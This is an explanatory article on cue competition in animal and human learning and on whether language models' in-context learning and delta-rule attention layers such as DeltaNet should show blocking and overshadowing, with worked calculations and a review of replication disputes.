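# Cue competition in language models: whether blocking, overshadowing, latent inhibition and recency appear in how models use context

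## What is cue competition, and what would count as an example of it in a prompt?

A cue is a signal that may predict an outcome, such as a tone before a shock or a food before an allergic reaction. When two cues predict the same outcome, animals and people often learn less about one because of the other. Psychologists call this family of effects cue competition and have studied it mainly through conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a neutral signal that regularly precedes food or pain. Language models also adapt to signals, namely the words, examples, instructions and documents in their prompts. Prompts often contain several signals that point to the same behavior, so it matters in practice whether those signals compete in the same way.

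### Kamin's blocking experiment

The best-known case of cue competition is blocking. The psychologist Leon Kamin (1967) trained hungry rats to press a bar for food, in experiments reported in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, a symposium paper published in 1969. While the rats pressed, he turned on a noise, a light or both for three minutes and then gave a half-second shock. A rat that expects a shock presses less, so Kamin measured learning with a suppression ratio, which is the number of bar presses during the cue divided by the total during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means the cue made no difference, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing.

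In the critical group, the noise alone preceded the shock on 16 trials, and the noise and light together preceded it on eight more. Kamin then presented the light by itself. The median ratio was .45, so the rats hardly slowed down. A control group that received only the eight trials with light and noise together had a ratio of .05, close to complete suppression, although light had preceded shock equally often in both groups. The rats that already had the noise as a reliable warning responded to the light about as weakly as rats that had received 24 noise trials and first encountered the light at the test (.44).

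In a companion paper, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin reported that prior training with the light blocked learning about the noise just as well as prior training with the noise blocked learning about the light. Tripling the number of joint trials to 24 left the ratio for the light at .45. Cutting the noise-alone trials from 16 to four partly blocked learning about the light, with a ratio of .26.

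Kamin's data ruled out the simple version of his first guess, that the rats failed to notice the light. Across 153 rats, the median ratio rose from .02 on the last noise-alone trial to .15 on the first trial with an added cue, before the rats could have learned anything from that trial's shock. A more sensitive test also showed that the rats had learned a little about the light. When Kamin later paired the light alone with shock, rats from the blocking procedure learned somewhat faster than rats new to the light (.28 against .38 over four trials), and a single joint trial produced the whole advantage. Raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he added the light nearly eliminated blocking (.14), but rats that received the strong shock throughout still showed it (.36). Kamin suggested that animals learn from an outcome only if it surprises them, an idea that the Rescorla-Wagner model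 later expressed as an equation.

### The neighboring effects

Several effects are related to blocking, and they are easiest to define by their experimental designs. In the table, A and B are cues, and an arrow means "followed by".

| Effect | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Test | Control | What counts as the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A → outcome | A and B → outcome | B alone | Phase 2 only, or an unrelated cue in place of A in phase 1 | Weaker response to B than in the control |
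| Backward blocking | A and B → outcome | A → outcome | B alone | An unrelated cue in place of A in phase 2 | Weaker response to B than in the control |
| Overshadowing | A and B → outcome | None | B alone | B → outcome, without A | Weaker response to B than in the control |
| Latent inhibition | B → nothing | B → outcome | B, during phase 2 | Phase 2 only | Slower learning about B than in the control |
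| Recency effect | A → outcome | A → no outcome | A alone | The same two phases in reverse order | Response closer to the later phase than to the earlier one |

Pavlov discovered overshadowing, in which a strong cue can keep a weak one from gaining control over behavior even when training starts with both together. Kamin reproduced it by pairing his light with a faint 50-decibel noise. Rats do learn about such a noise when it is the only cue, but after eight trials with both cues, the ratio was .03 for the light and .42 for the noise when each was tested alone. With an 80-decibel noise, both cues gained some control over the rats' behavior.

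In Lubow and Moore's classic experiment on latent inhibition, reviewed in *Human latent inhibition* (Byrom, Msetfi and Murphy, 2018), animals that had met a cue ten times without consequence later needed 26 trials to learn what it predicted, while animals new to the cue needed 19. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (Rottman and Zhang, 2025) describes the usual procedure for testing recency in people. A cause makes an effect more likely in the first half of the trials and less likely in the second half, so the average relation is zero. A negative final judgment shows recency, and a positive one shows the opposite effect, primacy.

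Latent inhibition and recency involve only one cue, so they are not cue competition in the strict sense. They matter here because a blocking experiment pairs one cue with the outcome before introducing the other, which also affects which cue is more familiar and which came last. An effect of familiarity or order can therefore be mistaken for competition.

### From the conditioning chamber to the prompt

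A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called its context, by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The context can include a developer instruction (text from whoever builds the application), the user's messages, documents from a search tool and the model's own earlier replies. The models that Chattaraj and Raj (2026) tested in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* have context limits ranging from 8,000 to 2 million tokens.

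Training sets a model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output, and ordinary use does not change them. The output still adapts to the context, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci" and then gives "goodbye", a model will supply the French. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that the term should cover any case in which earlier material in a sequence improves predictions about later material. That includes following an instruction or playing a role, so an instruction can be a cue just as an example can. However, an instruction such as "answer in French" works mostly because of the model's training, whereas a cue in Kamin's sense acquires its effect during the experiment.

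Thorwart and Livesey (2016), in *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes*, describe a blocking task that needs no shocks and is easy to put into text. People follow a patient's meals. At first, the patient has an allergic reaction after eating apples. Later, the patient has one after eating apples with beans, and also after eating carrots with dates. People then tend to rate beans as a less likely cause than carrots or dates, although all three foods preceded a reaction equally often.

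For a language model the foods should be imaginary, because a model arrives with knowledge of real ones. Lampinen and colleagues point to experiments in which examples with random answers still led to accurate performance, possibly because the examples only called up a task that the model knew from training. A food diary with the invented foods arvel (cue A), bonnick (cue B), cresp and dulmo avoids most of that trouble:

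| Part of the diary | Blocking prompt | Control prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–6 | Arvel → reaction (four days); dulmo → no reaction (two days) | Cresp → reaction (four days); dulmo → no reaction (two days) |
| Days 7–12 | Arvel and bonnick → reaction (four days); dulmo → no reaction (two days) | Arvel and bonnick → reaction (four days); dulmo → no reaction (two days) |
| Day 13, the test | Bonnick → ? | Bonnick → ? |

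Each food is a cue, the reaction is the outcome, and each day's line is a trial. The last line is the test, and the response is the probability the model gives to "reaction" as the next word. The dulmo days keep "reaction" from being the right continuation of every line. Cubillas, Vadillo and Matute (2017), in *Changes in Cue Configuration Reduce the Impact of Interfering Information*, used filler trials similarly, so that both outcomes occurred throughout their experiments with people.

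Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, applies the same mapping within attention, the component through which a model uses earlier tokens. The cue corresponds to a "key", a label under which the layer stores something. The outcome corresponds to the "value" stored under that key, and the test cue corresponds to the "query" that retrieves the value.

A model is a better subject than a rat in one respect, because an experimenter can test the same model under both conditions. A rat's training can't be undone, so each rat can serve in only one group. A model's weights don't change between prompts, so the same model can read both diaries from the same starting point. But the model's response is harder to interpret. A model that retains the whole diary can still use every line on day 13, so a weak response to bonnick may reflect how it uses those lines at the test rather than what it took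 from them earlier. The usual definition of cue competition includes both possibilities. *Selectivity in associative learning* (Boddez, Haesen and colleagues, 2014) applies the term to relations that a subject learns poorly and to relations that it learns but expresses poorly, as long as the presence of another predictor is the reason.

### Why everything depends on the control

If a model puts the chance of a reaction to bonnick at 30%, that number alone is not evidence of blocking. The model may be cautious about medical predictions, give little weight to lines in the middle of a diary, or generalize badly from a pair of foods to one of its members. The low estimate may also reflect overshadowing, which doesn't require the early arvel days. Nor does the diary determine the right answer, since bonnick might or might not cause reactions by itself. All these influences also act on the control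 prompt, so only a difference between the two prompts can show that the early arvel days affected the model's estimate for bonnick.

Qiao expresses the difference as a blocking index, which is one minus the ratio of the response to B after blocking training to the response to B in the control condition. If the model's answer were 30% in the blocking prompt and 80% in the control, the index would be 1 − 0.30/0.80, or about 0.63. If it were 30% in both, the index would be zero. Kamin's result can be put on the same scale by treating the suppression ratio's distance from .50 as the response. That distance was .05 in the blocked group and .45 in the control group, which gives an index of about 0.89.

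Kamin's main control group skipped phase 1, but this control works poorly in a prompt because the diary would be shorter, contain fewer reactions and mention bonnick nearer the beginning. Qiao's control instead uses an irrelevant cue in phase 1, as the diary does with cresp, so the length, position and number of reactions stay the same.

Kamin had a similar worry about unequal numbers of shocks, so he ran another group that received the same trials as the blocked rats in the opposite order, first noise with light and then noise alone. Their ratio to the light was .25, which is clearly less suppression than the main control group's .05. Further control groups showed that this difference came from the four-day delay between the rats' last trial with the light and the test, rather than from backward blocking.

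A second option is to put the comparison inside a single prompt, as the version with real foods does with carrots and dates. Carrots and dates overshadow each other, but neither was paired with the reaction on its own beforehand. Boddez and colleagues explain that researchers often use overshadowing as the control for blocking because it isolates the effect of the earlier training. Measuring overshadowing itself takes another prompt, in which bonnick precedes the reaction without arvel.

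Studies of people have often lacked the controls needed to identify these effects. In an experiment by Waldmann and Holyoak, people rated cue B more highly when the cover story presented the cues as symptoms of a disease than when it presented them as causes. The study had no control cues, so Thorwart and Livesey argue that it can't support a conclusion about blocking, whatever it shows about cover stories. Byrom and colleagues found the same problem in research on latent inhibition in adults. Of 59 studies, 52 reported poorer performance with a familiar cue, but the reviewers judged that none had the controls needed to attribute this to mere exposure.

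### Competition, conflict and interference

Much of the research on language models that sounds like cue competition is about conflict, where cues point to different outcomes. For example, if arvel has always been followed by a reaction and a doctor's note in the same prompt calls it harmless, the model has to favor one cue over the other. In cue competition, both cues predict the same outcome, and one ends up with less influence than it would otherwise have acquired.

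*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) sorts such knowledge conflicts into three kinds: those between the context and what a model learned in training, those between parts of the context, and those within what the model learned. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, focused on the second kind and gave seven models 5,781 problems with conflicting evidence. They found a bias toward earlier evidence. When documents described different things under one name, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured contribution to the summaries of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

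An engineer can use a bias of that kind to predict which source a model is likely to follow. But the bias does not show that this source reduced what the model learned from the other one, because a cue can prevail simply by being stronger or better placed. Blocking is also much harder to spot in ordinary use. As long as arvel and bonnick appear together, a model that has learned nothing from bonnick still predicts every reaction correctly, and the gap shows only when arvel is absent.

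Interference needs only one cue, which is paired with one outcome and later with another. In the diary, arvel might be followed by a rash in the first week and a fever in the second. Cubillas and colleagues used this design with people and compared the cue with one that had been paired only with the first outcome. They place latent inhibition in the same family because there, too, a cue means one thing first and another later.

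Many tests of this sort have been run on language models. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to the values of a set of labels, then asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily toward zero as updates accumulated, and the wrong answers were values that later updates had replaced. Chattaraj and Raj gave 39 models up to 300 successive values for each of 46 categories and asked for either the first value or the last. As the number of values per category rose from three to 300, average accuracy fell from 94% to 25% for the first value and from 94% to 3% for the last.

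This isn't blocking, even though early material keeps later material from having an effect. No second cue already predicts the outcome, and the later value is new information that the model could not already predict. Kamin's rats learned quickly when the outcome changed. Blocking experiments still need to account for this result, because a model with a strong preference for early material might respond weakly to bonnick for that reason alone. This is another reason to keep bonnick in the same position in both diaries.

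### Two terms with other meanings

"Blocked" has a second, unrelated sense in research on learning. Practice is blocked when examples of one kind are grouped together, and interleaved when the kinds alternate or come in random order. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, gave networks 32 items from two categories, either one category after the other or shuffled. When a simple rule separated the categories, networks that learned in context did better with the grouped order, an advantage that came from their earlier training on grouped sequences. Networks that learned by changing their weights did better with the shuffled order. This "blocking advantage" is a benefit of grouping and doesn't involve one cue losing influence to another. One prompt can still be blocked in both senses, because Kamin's design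 puts all the trials with A alone before the trials with A and B.

The term "overshadowing" also needs care, because "knowledge overshadowing" refers to a kind of hallucination in which the more common of two conditions in a question determines the answer and the rarer one has too little influence.

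## How do learning theories explain these effects, and how reliable are they?

In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an equation that expressed Kamin's idea about surprise. Later theories amended or replaced it, and they disagree about which of the related effects should occur. Whether the effects appear also depends on the experimental procedure, which matters when comparing a language model with an animal or a person.

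### The Rescorla-Wagner model

The model gives each cue a number V, its associative strength, which stands for how strongly the cue predicts the outcome. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a software tool for simulating conditioning, state the rule for how a cue's strength changes on a trial where it is present. In simplified notation:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, usually 1, and is 0 on trials without the outcome. ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, so the term in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rates α and β reflect how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. The examples below combine them into one rate of 0.3.

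Earlier models compared the outcome with the strength of one cue at a time. Rescorla and Wagner instead compared it with the summed strength of all the cues present. When one cue already predicts the outcome, the error is small, so a cue added alongside it gains little strength, which is blocking. Computer scientists call this kind of error-driven update a delta rule, and some attention layers use one. A Hebbian rule predicts no blocking, because it strengthens every cue present regardless of what the subject already expects.

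Suppose that A precedes the outcome eight times. On the first trial the error is 1, so A gains 0.3. On the second the error is 0.7, so A gains 0.21 and reaches 0.51. Each trial removes 30% of the remaining error, so A reaches 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.942 after eight trials. When B joins A, the error is only 0.058. The two cues split it equally, so B can gain at most 0.029, however long the joint training lasts. In the control condition, A and B both start at zero and split an error of 1.

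| Joint trials so far | Strength of B after blocking training | Strength of B in the control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.468 |
| 8 | 0.029 | 0.500 |

The ratio between the columns is the same in every row, apart from rounding, and the blocking index is always 0.942, which is A's strength at the end of phase 1. At this learning rate, four days of arvel alone in the food diary would raise arvel's strength to 0.76, so the model predicts a blocking index of 0.76 for bonnick.

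Kamin's results fit this relationship well if suppression is proportional to strength. His group with four noise-alone trials had an index of 0.47, which a learning rate of about 0.15 produces after four trials. The same rate predicts 0.92 after 16 trials, close to the 0.89 in his main group. The equation also explains his finding that a stronger shock nearly eliminated blocking, because a stronger shock raises λ. If λ rose from 1 to 1.5 when B first appeared, the error would be 0.558 and B could gain 0.279.

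Overshadowing follows from the same shared error. B approaches a strength of 1 when trained alone, but only 0.5 when trained with an equally noticeable A. The difference first appears on the second trial. Neither cue has any strength at first, so B gains 0.3 on the first trial with or without A. After the second trial, B has a strength of 0.51 if trained alone and 0.42 if trained with A. Cues that differ in noticeability share the total strength in proportion to their learning rates. With a rate of 0.3 for a bright light and 0.03 for a faint noise, the noise ends up at about 0.09, in line with Kamin's result for his faintest noise.

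The model also predicts a strong recency effect. A ends at 0.054 after eight trials with the outcome and then eight without it, but at 0.942 when the order is reversed.

### What the equation leaves out

According to this model, latent inhibition should not occur. If B appears ten times with no outcome, λ and B's strength are both 0, so there is no prediction error and B's strength does not change. B should then be as easy to learn about as a new cue, but Lubow and Moore's animals learned more slowly about a familiar cue.

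The equation also predicts no backward blocking. Joint training brings A and B to 0.5 each. Further trials with A alone raise A toward 1, but the equation updates only the cues that are present, so B stays at 0.5, as in the control, and the blocking index is zero. Because people do sometimes show backward blocking, it has been important in the debate over whether simple associative models can explain human causal learning, as McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues (2009) explain in *Cue Competition Effects and Young Children's Causal and Counterfactual Inferences*.

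Van Hamme and Wasserman (1994) proposed a fix that keeps most of the model. When A appears alone, it reminds the subject of its former partner B, and the absent B then has a negative learning rate. With a rate of −0.1 for B, the A-alone trials would lower B's associative strength from 0.5 toward 0.33.

### Attention that changes with experience

Rescorla and Wagner treated α as fixed. Mackintosh (1975) and then Pearce and Hall (1980) let it change with experience, but in opposite directions.

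In Mackintosh's theory, animals attend more to a cue that predicts the outcome better than others do, and less to one that predicts it worse. On the first joint trial of a blocking experiment, A's prediction falls short by 0.058 and B's by 1, so attention to B drops and later learning about it is slow. Attention drops only after that trial, so the animal should learn about B normally during it. This fits Kamin's finding that the little his blocked rats had learned about the light came from a single joint trial. The theory also explains latent inhibition, because attention to a cue that has predicted nothing drops before its training begins.

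Pearce and Hall proposed that animals attend to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. In a revised version that Fixman and colleagues simulate, attention after each trial is a weighted average of its previous value and the size of the latest prediction error:

new α = γ|λ − ΣV| + (1 − γ) × old α

With γ at 0.5 and α starting at 1, ten presentations of B alone reduce α to about 0.001. The animal then learns almost nothing from the first pairing of B with the outcome, but the surprise restores α to about 0.5. Familiarity with B therefore delays learning without preventing it, as in latent inhibition. Blocking occurs because A already predicts the outcome, so there is too little surprise to keep attention on B.

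Mackintosh's theory implies that animals will quickly learn something new about a cue that has reliably preceded food, while Pearce and Hall's implies that they will learn it slowly. Fixman and colleagues note experimental support for both, and one of the models in their software multiplies the two kinds of attention. However, changes in attention don't easily explain backward blocking. Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* that the two cues receive equal attention when joint training comes first.

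### Competition at the time of the test

According to the comparator hypothesis of Miller and Matzel (1988), the subject learns about B normally during joint training, and competition arises only at the test. When B appears alone, it brings A to mind, and A brings the outcome to mind. The stronger this indirect route is compared with B's direct link to the outcome, the weaker the response to B. Training with A strengthens the indirect route whether it comes before or after joint training, so the hypothesis explains backward blocking without extra assumptions.

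The hypothesis makes the distinctive prediction that repeatedly presenting A without the outcome after blocking training should restore the response to B, even without further training on B. Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller (1999) reported such a recovery, but Holland (1999) found none after either blocking or overshadowing.

Instance theories assume that memory stores a separate record of every trial, rather than associative strengths. A test cue retrieves all the records at once, each weighted by its similarity to the cue. Jamieson and colleagues (2010) used a model of this kind to explain how later trials can change the response to a cue that those trials did not include.

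Similarity alone can produce overshadowing in an instance model, because B by itself matches a record of B perfectly but only partly matches a record of A and B together. Blocking needs a further assumption, because records of A alone share no cue with B. They therefore don't affect what B retrieves, and the response to B is the same as in the control. An instance model could produce blocking by assuming, for example, that memory stores only the part of each trial that it did not already predict, but this reintroduces prediction error.

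### Competition as inference

People may also reason about causes. *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning* (Schmidt and De Houwer, 2019) describes how a person might think in a blocking experiment. A produces the outcome by itself, so when A and B occur together, A may be the whole cause, and the person can't tell whether B contributes. On this account, the person concludes that B's effect is unknown, not that B has no effect.

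A calculation shows how this differs from the Rescorla-Wagner model. Suppose that each food independently has a 30% chance of being a cause, that a cause always produces a reaction and that nothing else does. In the control diary, at least one of arvel and bonnick must be a cause. The prior probability of that was 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so the probability for bonnick rises from 0.30 to 0.30/0.51, or 0.59. In the blocking diary, arvel accounts for every reaction, so the probability for bonnick stays at 0.30. The blocking index is 0.49, compared with 0.76 from the Rescorla-Wagner equation. The order of the phases doesn't affect the inference, so backward blocking should be just as strong.

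Blocking depends on what the reasoner believes about how causes combine. If someone expects two causes to produce a worse reaction than one, and adding bonnick to arvel doesn't make the reaction worse, they can rule out bonnick completely. Beckers, Miller and colleagues (2006), in *Reasoning Rats*, argue that blocking is sensitive to such constraints on causal inference even in rats. McCormack and colleagues cite further evidence for reasoning in human adults, who show weaker cue competition when a second task occupies them during learning.

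Behavior that looks like inference need not come from deliberate reasoning. Barberia, Baetu and colleagues argue in *Do Associations Explain Mental Models of Cause?* that elements of standard associative theory can reproduce several apparently rational patterns, including sensitivity to causal structure. Nazlı and colleagues discuss a middle position, the Kalman filter, which is a Bayesian extension of the Rescorla-Wagner model. It tracks how uncertain each cue's strength is and how these uncertainties are related. After cues A and B are trained together, the filter can estimate the sum of their strengths well but not each strength separately, so later evidence that A is strong lowers its estimate for B.

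### Fifteen failures in rodents

All these theories treat blocking as something to explain, and textbooks present it as a standard result. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports 15 experiments on mice and rats, none of which produced a significant blocking effect. The procedures were based on published experiments that had found blocking, and control animals learned about an unrelated cue in phase 1. The experiments took place in three laboratories, with outcomes that included shocks and food.

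The last experiment was a preregistered replication of an earlier one that had found blocking. It used 60 rats and had an estimated chance of over 90% of detecting an effect of the original size. The rats in the blocking group learned about A as expected, but neither group responded to B. When the experimenters paired B alone with food, the rats learned about it within a day. A had apparently overshadowed B equally in both groups, which would have made blocking hard to detect.

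Maes and colleagues combined the results in a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are with and without an effect. The factor was 0.13, meaning the data were about eight times more probable without blocking. Excluding three experiments in which the control animals barely responded to B changed it only to 0.16. But some members of the team had obtained blocking in earlier work, and adding those 11 results raised the factor above 100 in favor of blocking. They concluded that the effect is real but depends on conditions that nobody has properly identified.

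They also suspect that journals have favored positive results and that many published controls were too weak. In one common design, cue A is first followed by the outcome and cue C by nothing. The experimenter then presents A with B and C with D, and the outcome follows each pair. If animals respond less to B than to D, A may have blocked learning about B, or the animals may have learned to disregard C and so learned unusually well about D.

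Soto (2018), in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that most of the failures were unsurprising. In ten of the experiments, A and B came from the same sense, such as two sounds. Several newer models imply that animals tend to treat similar cues as a single pattern. In these models, blocking shrinks either because what the animals know about A carries over only partly to the pair, or because they respond to A, B and the pair as if all three were the same cue. Three other experiments had the problem of low responding in the control group, leaving only two unexplained failures, both in mice.

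In their rejoinder, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018) objected that other researchers had obtained blocking with cues from the same sense. The newer models predict a complete absence of blocking only if animals merge the cues to an extreme degree, and they don't specify when that happens. Two of the three models that Soto simulated also imply weak responses to B in both groups, but most of the animals had responded strongly. Each of the ten experiments had at least a 70% chance of detecting blocking, so the chance that all ten would miss it was below 0.01%.

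That last figure is less decisive than it looks, because the estimates of statistical power came from published effect sizes, which would be too large if journals had favored successes. If the true effect is smaller, the failures may not be surprising. Soto's explanation also remains open, because Maes and colleagues knew of no rodent study that had tested whether blocking depends on the cues coming from the same sense. The same question applies to prompts, since two invented food names are arguably more like two tones than like a tone and a light.

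### Instructions, age and order in people

Schmidt and De Houwer tested whether people show cue competition when they aren't trying to learn. Participants pressed a key to report the color of a word, a shape or a word inside a shape. Each word or shape appeared in one color 80% of the time, and people responded faster and more accurately to the usual color, often without noticing the pattern. In the overshadowing experiment, with 139 participants, the speed advantage was 36 milliseconds for words previously seen inside shapes and 31 milliseconds for words seen alone. For shapes, the figures were 37 and 42 milliseconds. The response times showed no sign of overshadowing, although the error rates were less clear.

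The group sizes in the blocking experiments add up to 1,240 people, though the paper gives a total of 1,510. Participants first saw only words or only shapes, and then both together. Among participants who were not told to learn, the cue trained first had no advantage over the added cue in speed (−2 milliseconds) or errors (−0.2 percentage points). Among those told to work out which words and shapes went with which colors, the first cue had an advantage of 19 milliseconds in speed, which was not statistically significant, and 2.4 percentage points in errors, which was significant.

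The conclusion also depends on the measure. When Schmidt and De Houwer asked the uninstructed participants which color had gone with each item, the participants were right about 56% of the time for the initially trained cue and 51–52% for the added one. The same people could therefore show blocking in their explicit judgments but not in their key presses. Schmidt and De Houwer suggest that people learn about both cues automatically and then use deliberate reasoning to suppress what they learned about the added one. The effects in the instructed group were weak, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

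McCormack and colleagues tested children for cue competition with a box that lit up and played a tune when certain objects, called blickets, were on top. In their first experiment, children saw two objects set off the box together, then saw one of them either set it off alone or fail to. Four-year-olds were less likely to call the other object a blicket if the first had worked alone, which resembles backward blocking. But this comparison has the same flaw as the design with C and D, because when one object fails alone, that is strong evidence that the other is a blicket.

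A second experiment, with 84 children in the analysis, added control trials in which the object shown alone had never been part of the pair. Five- and six-year-olds still showed blocking, about equally in both orders, as an inference account predicts. Four-year-olds no longer did, and most of them answered as if every object was a blicket unless they had seen it fail. The age boundary isn't firm, since an earlier study that McCormack and colleagues describe found modest blocking in four-year-olds as well as eight-year-olds.

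Nazlı and colleagues found a different pattern in adults. Participants saw one picture and then another, and classified the second as electronic or not. They weren't told that the first picture predicted the second, but they responded faster when the second was the expected one. In the forward blocking experiment, this speed advantage was larger for B than for the control cue, the opposite of blocking. In the backward version, it disappeared for B but not for the control cue. Each experiment's final analysis included 50 participants.

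The researchers suggest that in the forward version, B drew attention because it was new while A was already familiar. The choice of control may have contributed, since participants had seen the picture that followed B 30 more times than the picture that followed the control cue. None of the theories above predicts this combination without an extra assumption. The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts only forward blocking, while causal inference predicts both forward and backward blocking.

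### What a human or animal baseline has to specify

The blocking index shows several of these results together. The studies use different units, so the sign and rough size matter more than the exact values.

| Subjects and procedure | Response to B after blocking training | Response to B in the control | Blocking index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamin's rats, forward (suppression, as distance from .50) | .05 | .45 | 0.89 |
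| Children aged 5–6, forward ("yes" answers out of two), McCormack and colleagues | 1.13 | 1.57 | 0.28 |
| Children aged 5–6, backward | 1.00 | 1.52 | 0.34 |
| Children aged 4, forward | 1.89 | 1.94 | 0.03 |
| Children aged 4, backward | 1.84 | 1.89 | 0.03 |
| Adults viewing pictures, forward (advantage in milliseconds), Nazlı and colleagues | 19 | 8 | −1.4 |
| Adults viewing pictures, backward | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |

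The value of −1.4 is especially unstable because the control advantage of 8 milliseconds was not reliably different from zero. Even so, a language model with an index near zero would resemble four-year-olds, one near 0.3 would resemble children a year or two older, and one near 0.9 would resemble Kamin's rats. Any of these could be called "human-like" or "animal-like" with a suitably chosen baseline. Such a description is testable only if it includes the order of the phases, the control, the instructions and the response measured in the comparison experiment.

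## Which attention mechanisms should produce cue competition?

Language models use several kinds of attention layer, which store earlier tokens in different ways. One kind follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule exactly, so it should show blocking, while some others can't show it within a single layer. The calculations below describe one or a few layers with idealized inputs, so they are only hypotheses about large models, which have dozens of layers.

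### Keys, values and queries

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies that list by three matrices, which stay fixed after training, to get a key, a value and a query. To compare a token's query with an earlier token's key, the layer multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. A larger sum means a closer match. The layer then returns a blend of the earlier tokens' values.

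Suppose each food in the food diary has a key with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere: (1, 0, 0) for arvel, (0, 1, 0) for bonnick and (0, 0, 1) for cresp. A day with both arvel and bonnick then has the key (1, 1, 0). The value is 1 for a reaction and 0 for none. This simplifies real text, where the foods and the reaction are separate tokens. Earlier parts of the model would have to combine them before a layer could store a whole day as one key and one value.

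Softmax attention, the standard mechanism, keeps every key and value, so its cost grows with the length of the context. Linear attention keeps only a memory of fixed size, S. This is normally a grid of numbers, but with a single yes-or-no outcome it shrinks to one number per food. Plain linear attention updates the memory by adding the outcome to the entry of every food present:

new S = S + vk

This is a Hebbian rule. DeltaNet, a later form of linear attention, stores only the part of the outcome that the memory failed to predict:

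new S = S + a(v − k·S)k

Here k·S is what the memory already returns for that key, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) also describes replacing the Hebbian term with an error term. DeltaNet became practical for moderately large language models after *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) introduced a faster way to train it.

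Qiao proves by substitution that DeltaNet's update is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. On a day with arvel and bonnick, k·S is the sum of their two entries, which is ΣV. The value v corresponds to λ, and the rate a corresponds to αβ. The entry for each food present therefore changes by αβ(λ − ΣV), while the entry for cresp doesn't change because the key has a 0 in that position. If v contains several numbers, the layer runs a separate Rescorla-Wagner update for each one.

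The match has limits. Rescorla and Wagner's learning rates are fixed properties of the cue and the outcome, whereas DeltaNet computes its rate from the current token. A layer can also store bonnick under one key and look it up with a different query. And the equation describes how the memory changes while the model processes a prompt, not how training sets the weights.

### The diary under each rule

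This example uses the four arvel days and four joint days of the blocking diary. The control diary is the same except that cresp replaces arvel on the early days. The dulmo days don't matter yet, because an outcome of 0 leaves both kinds of memory unchanged when they predict nothing for dulmo. Under the Hebbian rule, the entries for arvel, bonnick and cresp change as follows.

| | Blocking diary | Control diary |
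|---|---|---|
| After four days with one food | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4 |
| After four days with arvel and bonnick | 8, 4, 0 | 4, 4, 4 |

Bonnick ends at 4 in both diaries, so the blocking index is exactly 0. Some linear attention layers shrink the whole memory slightly at each step. That doesn't create blocking, because bonnick's entry starts at zero in both diaries and the joint days that follow are identical. Qiao confirmed that the index stays at 0 even when the amount of shrinkage depends on the current token.

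For the delta rule, the earlier Rescorla-Wagner calculation extends to any learning rate. After p arvel days, the error on the first joint day is (1 − a)ᵖ, compared with 1 in the control. Each joint day then shrinks the error by the same factor in both diaries, so bonnick's gains stay in that ratio and the number of joint days cancels out:

blocking index = 1 − (1 − a)ᵖ

With a rate of 0.3 and eight trials of A alone, Qiao's simulated DeltaNet memory matched the earlier figure of 0.942.

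Overshadowing also distinguishes the two rules. Qiao simulated 12 trials that paired cue B with a cue A whose key was three times as large, then compared the response to B with the response after training B alone. The ratio was 0.135 for DeltaNet and 0.990 for the Hebbian rule. A similar ratio for DeltaNet can be calculated by hand. At Qiao's rate of 0.1, the first joint trial eliminates the error, so the response to B reaches 0.1 and stays there. After 12 trials alone, it would reach 1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72, and 0.1/0.72 is about 0.14.

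Comparing A with B within the pair would have been misleading. A ended up about three times as strong as B under both rules, simply because its key was larger. Only a comparison with the B-alone condition shows that A's presence weakened B under DeltaNet but had almost no effect on it under the Hebbian rule.

### Forgetting, key length and similar cues

*Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forgetting gate to the delta rule. The layer multiplies its memory by a number g between 0 and 1 before each update. The gate makes room for new material but also weakens blocking, as Qiao's results show for a learning rate of 0.3 and eight trials of A alone.

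| Gate g | After 1 joint trial | After 4 | After 8 | After 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.942 |
| 0.98 | 0.890 | 0.848 | 0.783 | 0.666 |
| 0.90 | 0.712 | 0.548 | 0.363 | 0.156 |

With a gate of 0.9, the memory loses a tenth of its contents before every trial, so A's prediction reaches only 0.79 in the first phase and falls to 0.71 on the first joint trial. That leaves an error of 0.29, from which B gains 0.09, compared with 0.30 in the control. Without forgetting, learning would stop once the two cues together predicted the outcome, and B's disadvantage would be permanent. Forgetting creates new error before each trial, and A and B gain equally from each correction, so A's initial advantage fades.

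For the food diary's four arvel days and four joint days, the same equations give an index of 0.47 with a gate of 0.9, compared with 0.76 without forgetting. The dulmo days would lower the index further, since the gate acts on those days too. In a real model the gate varies from token to token, so predicting the size of the effect requires measuring the gates.

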